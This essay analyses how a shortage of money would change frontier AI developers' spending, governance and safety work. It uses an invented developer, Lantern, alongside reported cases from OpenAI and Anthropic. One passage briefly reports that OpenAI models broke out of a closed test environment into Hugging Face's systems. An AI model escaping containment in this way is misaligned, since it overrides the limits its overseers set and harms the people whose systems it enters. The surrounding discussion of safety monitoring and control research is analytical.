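A company that relies on a supplier's loans can fail soon after the supplier stops lending, as the American telecoms company Winstar did. Lucent had agreed to lend Winstar money to build its network, largely with Lucent's own equipment. In spring 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. A court later ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before it failed. Suppliers that rush to recover their money from a struggling customer may therefore have to give it back.

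The similarities with AI are strongest for Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed to build capacity for customers that may not be able to pay. Their lenders are already charging more. Suppliers also help finance their customers, as Lucent did.

But the telecoms companies had far more capacity than they could sell. After the crash, only a few per cent of American long-distance fibre was in use, according to estimates. AI developers currently have too little compute, and Anthropic paid extra for $5 billion of it in the third quarter. This shortage is the main reason to doubt that AI will follow the same path soon. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because telecoms companies also believed that demand was growing much faster than it was. Many repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year.

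AI's largest builders are also much richer than the new telecoms companies were, many of which had no profitable business to fall back on. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made about $128 billion of operating profit in a single quarter. But that protection is shrinking. 虎嗅网 reports that Goldman Sachs expected capital expenditure at those four companies and Oracle to use up 96% of their operating cash flow this year.

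A crash in AI could be worse than the telecom crash in one respect, because chips don't last as long as cable. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and the cables carried internet traffic for many years afterwards. Someone who bought a failed developer's chips at a similar discount might get only a few useful years from them, though the buildings and power connections would last much longer.

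## What developers change when money is short

A developer that expects to run short of cash has to spend less, earn more or get someone else to cover its costs. Managers can make some of these changes in days and reverse them later, while others take months or are permanent. The table lists the main changes roughly in the order a developer would prefer to make them.

| Choice | How soon it helps | What it costs |
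|---|---|---|
| Buy less optional compute | Days to about three months | Slower service and less research |
| Run fewer research experiments | At once, if the developer can stop paying for the chips or sell their use | Weaker models in a year or two |
| Hire less | Months | Delayed projects, and staff who leave for competitors |
| Close products | Weeks to months | Users and partners |
| Raise prices or limit free use | The next bill | Customers |
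| Sell advertising or other new products | Six months or more | Staff, compute and some users' trust |
| Delay the next large training run | Months, and not at all if the chips are already reserved | The developer's place at the frontier |
| Sell the company or merge it | Months | Independence |

Companies don't follow this order strictly. OpenAI was already testing advertisements in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), a month before it decided to close a product.

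### Why the cuts fall on whatever has no contract

Suppose Lantern, the invented developer, now spends $240 million a year, $144 million of it on take-or-pay compute. It wants to spend 20% less, which is $48 million. It still has to pay the $144 million, so the whole cut has to come out of the other $96 million, which shrinks by half. The general rule is:

Cut to flexible spending = cut to total spending ÷ flexible share of spending

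Here that is 20% ÷ 40%, or 50%. If contracts covered 85% of Lantern's spending, a 20% cut would be impossible without breaking one.

Anthropic's contracts cost $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, and everything else costs about $18 billion at the third-quarter rate. To cut the total by a fifth without ending any contracts, Anthropic would have to stop nearly all its other spending, including salaries. If it gave notice on its SpaceX agreements as early as it could, it would save about $12 billion by the end of September 2027, provided the $70.7 billion includes SpaceX's fees, as it probably does. It would then need to cut its other spending by only about 30%.

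Cutting its spending by 58% would end OpenAI's cash burn, but the company can't cut that much if contracts already commit it to more than 42% of that spending. OpenAI hasn't published what share its contracts cover.

Stopping an experiment on reserved chips doesn't save cash by itself. The developer has to use the chips for something else, such as serving customers or replacing compute it rents at short notice. It might rent them out, as SpaceX does with its own chips, if the contract allows. Moving chips from research to serving customers works well when customers are waiting, but it does little for a developer with weak demand, which is the developer most likely to be short of money.

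Take-or-pay contracts also make price rises riskier. If Lantern raised its prices by 10% and customers used 5% less, its revenue would rise by 4.5%. If they used 20% less, revenue would fall by 12%, and Lantern would still have to pay for the idle chips.

Research is the largest pool of spending, but outsiders can't tell how much of it a developer could stop quickly. Stan reports that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025 and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. The research figure includes compute, some of which OpenAI had probably reserved in advance. If OpenAI had spent nothing on sales and marketing and lost no sales as a result, it would still have had an operating loss of about $15 billion.

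Delaying the next large training run may save less than it seems to. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. No large developer is known to have delayed a run for lack of money in 2026. OpenAI slowed model development in August, but for security and alignment reasons, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

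### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In March, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their flagship data-centre site in Abilene, Texas. Negotiations had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the project, while work continued on the eight buildings already planned for OpenAI (O'Brien, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*, 2026).

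In April OpenAI paused the Stargate UK data center project. It said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) gives another reason, that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before listing on the stock market.

OpenAI had also wanted to own data centres, but lenders refused to finance their construction because the company had never made a profit, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. It signed agreements to rent other companies' capacity instead. Renting spares a developer the cost of building, but long-term contracts can make it harder to cut spending later.

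None of this seems to have reduced the total compute OpenAI wants. At the end of April 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that its strategy had not changed, although its financing models might. By then it had secured more than 10 gigawatts of American capacity, including over 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, when it also dropped the Abilene expansion and paused the British project.

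By July OpenAI was planning to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure by 2030, 43% more than its February target of $600 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the two figures may not cover the same things. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion. Planned spending can rise while forecast cash burn falls because partners are paying for much of the construction.

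OpenAI made clearer cuts to its products. In March it said it would close Sora, its video app, six months after launching it. Sora used a lot of compute, and downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. The closure also ended Disney's agreement to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, before Disney had paid any of it. That money would have covered about eight days of OpenAI's forecast burn for 2026, so the chips Sora ran on were probably worth more to OpenAI than the investment.

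Competition was another reason. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company couldn't let "side quests" distract it, and executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Axios, citing The Information, reports that Altman also passed oversight of safety and security to colleagues to concentrate on raising capital and securing compute.

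OpenAI planned to double its workforce to 8,000, according to the trade publication Capacity, so its cuts didn't start with staff. That makes sense because salaries are small compared with compute bills, and a developer that wants more business customers needs people to sell to them.

The new revenue has grown quickly from a small base. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising in ChatGPT had reached a run-rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, and presented the advertisements as a way to keep a free version available. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the run-rate was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion by early December, but the higher figure followed a jump on Cyber Monday, a big day for online shopping. Even if that figure lasted and advertising cost nothing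 to run, a year of it would cover about 24 days of OpenAI's 2026 burn. Forlini reports that OpenAI is also selling cybersecurity products through a programme called Daybreak.

In December OpenAI reportedly told employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). More than nine in ten of its users don't pay, so each new user tends to add to its compute bill and brings in little revenue except from advertising.

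These changes are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in a real cash crisis. It closed Sora a week before completing its $122 billion round, when it was shorter on chips than on money. Most of the changes were already months old when *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported the autumn shortfall. Only the December instruction to staff came afterwards, and OpenAI's preparations to list its shares could also explain it.

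### Giving up independence

Inflection's deal with Microsoft was one of three in 2024 in which a larger firm hired a smaller developer's leaders and many of its researchers, and paid to license its technology.

| Developer | Larger firm | Date | Investors' money raised before the deal | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | More than $1 billion | About $650 million |
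| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | About $415 million | About $330 million |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | More than $150 million | About $2.7 billion |

Adept was the most open of the three about money, saying that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising funds for its models. Character.AI turned to models trained by other companies, and Inflection moved from its consumer chatbot to services for businesses. All three companies survived but stopped competing to build the most capable models.

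The larger firms did not buy the companies outright, so the deals did not look like ordinary takeovers. Britain's competition authority still treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, and cleared it in September 2024. The deals often suited the staff, with researchers moving to companies that had more chips. Character.AI's investors also made a large profit.

xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026 in an exchange of shares that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so xAI wasn't handing itself to a stranger, and he gave building data centres in space as a reason for the merger. But xAI had reportedly used about $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025. It had raised $20 billion in January, so it was not about to run out, but it would have had to keep returning to investors. After the merger it could draw on SpaceX's money instead.

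### How investors' conditions changed OpenAI

Investors can also ask a developer to change its legal form. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, its nonprofit kept control and investors accepted a cap on their returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, with the right to reclaim the money or turn it into debt if the company didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank set an earlier deadline when it led the $40 billion round of March 2025. It could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. Together, the two conditions put up to $26.6 billion at risk, about twice OpenAI's revenue for 2025.

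OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have given the nonprofit shares in exchange for its control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge that plan because they protect charities' assets in their states. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, which made it simpler to list the company on a stock market. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps. It received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough.

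The attorneys general obtained the limits on investors' power. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. At least two Foundation directors must eventually be people who don't sit on the company's board.

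Investors changed how OpenAI shares its profits but did not take control of it. They accepted that outcome, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December. OpenAI's managers also wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money, so the investors' conditions were not the only cause of the change. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the result was the best OpenAI could manage under the constraints it faced once it needed funds, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*.

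### Who can outvote investors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its founders set up its defences before it listed. It has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
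| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust can appoint and remove most of the directors but doesn't set strategy or run the business day to day. The founders choose the other directors through their single Class F share.

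Selling new shares dilutes the founders' financial stake but not their 50.1% of the general votes. The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly 9% of the company at the listing. If the share price fell by 90%, to $8.30, and Anthropic then had to raise $100 billion, it would sell about 12 billion new shares, and the founders' financial stake would shrink to less than 6%.

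*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes limits on the founders' control. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

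Investors seem to have lost the power to abolish the Trust. In June, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of them could do so. Mowshowitz reads the structure in the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders can't reach even a simple majority of the general votes on their own.

At OpenAI, protection from investors depends on the Foundation, but nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. They would have to weigh the Foundation's mission against a financing deal they might be trying to complete as company directors. Fried doubts that they are any more constrained than the directors of 2023 were.

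### Whether votes protect a company that needs money

Founders with a voting majority can stop shareholders from replacing directors or forcing a sale, but they can't make anyone buy new shares, lend money or deliver chips. If Lantern's only willing investor asks it to close a research group, its founders can refuse, but they may agree if the company has four months of cash left.

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that votes aren't enough to keep control. In 2024 investors couldn't outvote the nonprofit, which chose every director, but they still got uncapped shares by making them a condition of funding that OpenAI wanted. A year earlier, the directors had used their formal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which could afford to hire them, and the board reversed its decision within days.

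Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, found a similar failure at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. The next year, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel. Their sample is only three companies, and one of them, Anthropic, hasn't yet faced a serious conflict of this kind.

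Voting control might make money harder to raise. Axios suggested in June that some investors could value Anthropic's shares less because of its public purpose, but the company's $117.6 billion listing shows that this didn't deter many of them. Investors also haven't generally done badly when founders kept extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show that founder control caused the gains, because the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can insist on extra votes.

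Votes protect a developer from investors' demands mainly while it also has cash. Under the earlier stress test's assumptions, Anthropic could pay its bills until September 2030 without new investors, so its founders could refuse almost any demand from investors. OpenAI could pay its bills until late 2027 at best. Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if its structure prevented it from going public at a reasonable price.

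Anthropic is still more vulnerable to pressure from its suppliers than from its shareholders. Amazon and Google have no general voting rights through their Class N shares, but Anthropic needs their chips and data centres. Amazon could therefore influence Anthropic more by negotiating over capacity than by acting as a shareholder.

### The case for scarcity

Having less money might do developers some good. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it, and that having to repay debt makes them more careful. OpenAI's closure of Sora fits his argument reasonably well, because the company gave up an expensive app that was losing its audience and used the compute for work it considered more important. If investors asked harder questions, developers might also sign fewer contracts that depend on optimistic sales forecasts.

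Some people who think AI is advancing too fast would also welcome a shortage because smaller budgets could slow the race to build more capable models. How much they would slow it depends on whether the shortage lasts. Suppose the computing power used for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. If every developer's budget halved once and then grew at the old pace, each new size of model would arrive only six months late. If growth instead fell to twofold a year, a 16-fold increase would take four years instead of two.

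Either effect requires nearly all developers to be short of money at once. If only OpenAI had to cut back, Anthropic and Alphabet could carry on spending. The researchers who left Inflection, Adept and Character.AI kept building models at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had far more money to spend.

A developer short of money may also cut the wrong things, such as patient research. It has most reason to keep whatever will bring in revenue before the next funding round, and a faster model release may do that better. Cutting individual projects doesn't necessarily shrink a developer's overall plans, either. OpenAI raised its planned compute spending in the same year that it closed products and looked for new income.

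## Whether less money would mean less safety work

Most safety work is not covered by a supplier's contract, so a developer that runs short of cash can cut it. The costs of safety include researchers' pay, the compute they use, outside testing, security to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), and revenue lost by delaying or withholding a model. Outsiders have a few partial figures for these costs but no total for any frontier developer.

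### What developers spend now

The most useful figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic published the 6% figure in September, when it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public how it divides its compute.

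The 6% figure covers one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. It is a share of research compute, not of all compute. If half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter went on research, which is only a guess, safety research used about $300 million that quarter, a rate of $1.2 billion a year.

Staff cost much less. Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety, as Deutscher reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026). That is about 2% of its 5,300 employees. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, including shares, the move shifts about $100 million of work a year from other projects to safety.

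Anthropic is more guarded about safety in its prospectus than in its public statements. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that. But Anthropic warned investors in the November amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Rijo explains that this could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic's safety costs could therefore rise soon, whatever happens to its revenue.

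### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute has since grown about threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for Epoch AI. If its compute grew at the same rate, the amount secured by mid-2023 would be about a twenty-seventh of the amount three years later, and a fifth of it would be less than 1% of the later total. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of its compute would have shrunk.

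OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept it. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20%. OpenAI also never made clear how it would calculate the 20%.

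Microsoft was funding OpenAI generously at the time, so a lack of investors was not the obvious cause. But OpenAI's products needed the same scarce chips as its safety team. A safety team can therefore lose its compute even in a boom, if other teams can use it to make money sooner.

OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety work since then. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it broke up its small Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other groups. It also advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, at a salary of $555,000. Neither the reorganisations nor the advertisement shows whether total safety spending rose or fell.

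OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and said it wouldn't charge customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add about 2% to the total compute bill.

### What a delay costs

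A developer that postpones training for safety reasons still has to pay for the chips it reserved and waits longer for revenue from the new model. Both are safety costs, although neither appears in a safety team's budget.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

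Anthropic hasn't published what the delay cost, but its contracts allow a rough estimate. They cost an average of $1.36 billion a week in the year from October 2026, so Anthropic owes about $8.2 billion over six weeks whether or not it trains anything. Most of that pays for chips that serve customers or run other research. The delay wastes only the chips Anthropic had set aside for the postponed run and can't use for anything else. The table shows the waste in billions of dollars.

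| Share of compute set aside for the run | If all of it sits idle | If Anthropic finds a use for half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's revenue was about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would raise that by 10% to 25%, launching it six weeks late would cost another $0.8 billion to $2.0 billion. Altogether, the delay might cost between $1 billion and $4.5 billion, which is less than 2% of the roughly $242 billion that Anthropic had after its listing.

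The pause could also have cost Anthropic almost nothing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that someone inside the company would probably expose it. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what Anthropic was using its chips for at the time.

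The same delay would be much more dangerous for a company that was short of money. Suppose Lantern, the invented developer, has $30 million left and burns $5 million a month. In two months it will release a model that brings in an extra $4 million a month. It will then have $20 million, which will last another 20 months because it will burn only $1 million a month. If caution delays the release by six weeks, Lantern will have $12.5 million at release, enough for another 12.5 months. The delay shortens its total runway from 22 months to 16.

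OpenAI slowed down in August. Constantin reports that for two weeks it stopped training its newest models with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, while it strengthened its research systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model.

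OpenAI's slowdown shows that a developer burning cash quickly can still put safety ahead of speed. But OpenAI wasn't short of cash in August, so the slowdown doesn't show what it would do if it were.

### What it would cost not to release a model

Withholding a model costs more than delaying it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think researchers will solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who know what releasing these models would mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

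OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A developer that uses a dangerous model only for its own research gives up revenue without removing the risk.

A developer that stopped releasing better models might stop growing or lose customers to competitors' newer ones. In the earlier stress test, Anthropic could survive either outcome for more than three years without raising more money, but OpenAI could last only about a year, even if it didn't increase its spending. Anthropic could therefore withhold a model for a year or more without running out of money, while OpenAI would need new investors or deep cuts fairly soon.

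### Airlines, factories and product recalls

No one has data on how a large group of AI developers behaves when money is short, but economists have studied the question in older industries, where accidents happen often enough to count.

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) covers 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. A margin five percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 5% lower the next year. The link was clearest among smaller airlines and weak or absent among the largest. Bad management could still have caused both low profits and accidents, and much of the data comes from before 1978, when the government controlled American air fares and routes.

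In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw matched American companies' finances with government survey data on injuries at their individual workplaces. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, and they rose after cash flow fell and dropped after it improved. To get closer to cause and effect, they also studied events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a 2004 law that temporarily let American companies bring home foreign profits at a low tax rate. Companies with more injuries were worth less, so cutting safety spending didn't necessarily benefit shareholders. However, employers report these injuries themselves, and a struggling company may report them differently.

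Debt seems to affect customers as well as workers. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more product recalls and more serious ones. Recalls are an imperfect measure of bad products because someone has to find the fault and act on it. A company short of money might put off a costly recall, in which case the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

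Pollution is probably the most useful comparison for AI, because most of the harm falls on people who neither work for the company nor buy from it. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (2022), Qiping Xu and Taehyun Kim studied the toxic releases that American factories reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. Factories released more when their owners had trouble raising money, because the owners weighed the cost of pollution controls against possible legal penalties. The effect was stronger where regulators and outside monitors were weaker.

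All four studies suggest that companies short of money cut back on preventing harm. AI developers have the same incentive, because skipping prevention saves money now, while the harm may come later or fall on someone else.

However, an airline with more money doesn't usually fly a more dangerous kind of aircraft, while a developer with more money may train a more dangerous model. Accident rates per flight therefore don't show how money changes the size of the danger, which is half of the question for AI. The studies also cover many companies and frequent, measurable harms. Frontier AI has few developers, and the worst accidents people fear have never happened, so a developer could cut too much safety work for years without any visible effect.

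### Is safety the first thing to go?

The industry studies support the view that managers cut safety early because its benefits are distant. Owen Lamont's finding that oil companies made most of their 1986 cuts in divisions they had been subsidising also supports it. Other parts of an AI company likewise have to subsidise safety research, because it brings in little revenue.

But safety research budgets are small, so cutting them would save little. If OpenAI spent about $300 million a quarter on compute for safety research, the rough estimate for Anthropic, stopping all of it would reduce its cash burn by only about 2%. Dismissing safety researchers would save even less and could alarm customers, regulators and the remaining staff. A developer would be more tempted to skip a safety delay, because that can save billions of dollars and outsiders may never learn that it considered one.

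Managers under financial pressure would probably also cut some kinds of safety work before others. Monitoring can prevent an embarrassing break-in next month, while research into controlling a model much smarter than people may not produce useful results for years and needs chips that could serve customers now. If the Superalignment team's experience is typical, that research would lose its compute first.

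Competition can also reduce safety work, even when a developer has plenty of money. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind is too damaging. Anthropic had more than $120 billion at the time. If Benton is right, having plenty of money doesn't by itself lead a developer to spend enough on safety.

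### Would customers and regulators protect it?

Some safety spending also brings in customers. A bank won't use a model that leaks its data or attacks its systems, so a developer that wants the bank's business has to prevent both, however little cash it has. Amodei argues that competition for staff also encourages safety work. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls this a "cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised.

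Customers mostly pay for protection they can see and benefit from. They have less reason to pay extra for a model whose developer has reduced a small risk of disaster for everyone. The pressure from recruits also depends on money, since a developer that has stopped hiring doesn't have to impress applicants.

Regulators can make developers keep up safety work when money is short if the penalties are large enough. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic more than a thousand times as much, so such a fine would do little to make a developer short of money wait. European fines can be far larger because they rise with a company's revenue.

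Xu and Kim's findings suggest that how strictly a rule is enforced matters as much as the rule itself. A developer in financial trouble is most likely to keep doing the safety work that outsiders check.

### Would scarcity buy time?

A slowdown caused by a shortage of money makes AI safer only if safety work continues in the extra time. Suppose Lantern spends $10 million a year on safety research and is two years from building a dangerous model. Suppose also that losing half its research money would double that time to four years. The table shows how much Lantern would spend on safety research before it builds the model, in millions of dollars.

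| What Lantern does | Safety spending per year | Years until the model | Total safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full budget | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Halves everything | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Cuts safety by three-quarters | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Protects safety completely | 10 | 4 | 40 |

Halving everything leaves Lantern no better prepared, at least by this measure. The slowdown helps only if Lantern cuts safety less than the rest, and the industry studies suggest it would cut safety more. The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers and governments outside Lantern would also get two more years. But it also leaves out the possibility that another developer builds the model first.

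The length of a delay matters too. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's delay in one stage of training doesn't hold up everyone else's research. Lifland, of the same group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and probably an international agreement, since America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown needed. A funding shortage that hit only American developers would reduce that lead.

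### Does plenty buy speed?

Abundant money pays for both capability and safety work. You estimates Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. If safety's share of research had stayed at 6%, safety researchers would have had far more compute than before, but so would the people making models more powerful. Mills's sources say the gap between what the best models can do and how well people can control them is still widening.

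More money helps safety only if the developer spends it on safety. Anthropic's listing made its six-week delay easy to afford, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan has a strong reason to spend new money on faster AI research.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety compute has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but people also spend longer exposed to the risk at each level of capability. Taking it from customers does not change the pace of capability progress, but customers get less service.

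In Gan's main example, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both starting figures are assumptions, so the results are better for comparing policies than for forecasting. The best policy Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

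A developer short of money would struggle to follow this advice, because customers are its main source of cash. Anthropic could serve fewer customers for a while and live on the money from its listing. OpenAI reportedly told staff in December to focus on short-term revenue, which makes it harder to give customers' chips to safety researchers. A moderate shortage would therefore probably reduce compute for safety while development continued at almost the same pace. A deep, industry-wide shortage would probably slow capabilities progress enough to matter, but nobody knows how much safety work would survive.

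### Outside research that depends on share prices

If developers cut their safety research, universities and nonprofits could continue theirs, but a growing part of these groups' potential funding comes from shares in the developers. A fall in share prices could therefore hurt research inside and outside the companies at the same time.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways that Anthropic and its founders give. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. It also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

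Suppose a long-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares to a charity and Anthropic adds 30,000. At $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, the gift is worth $3.5 million. If the price halves before the charity sells the shares, the charity gets $1.75 million and can hire only half as many researchers, even though the employee and Anthropic have kept their promises.

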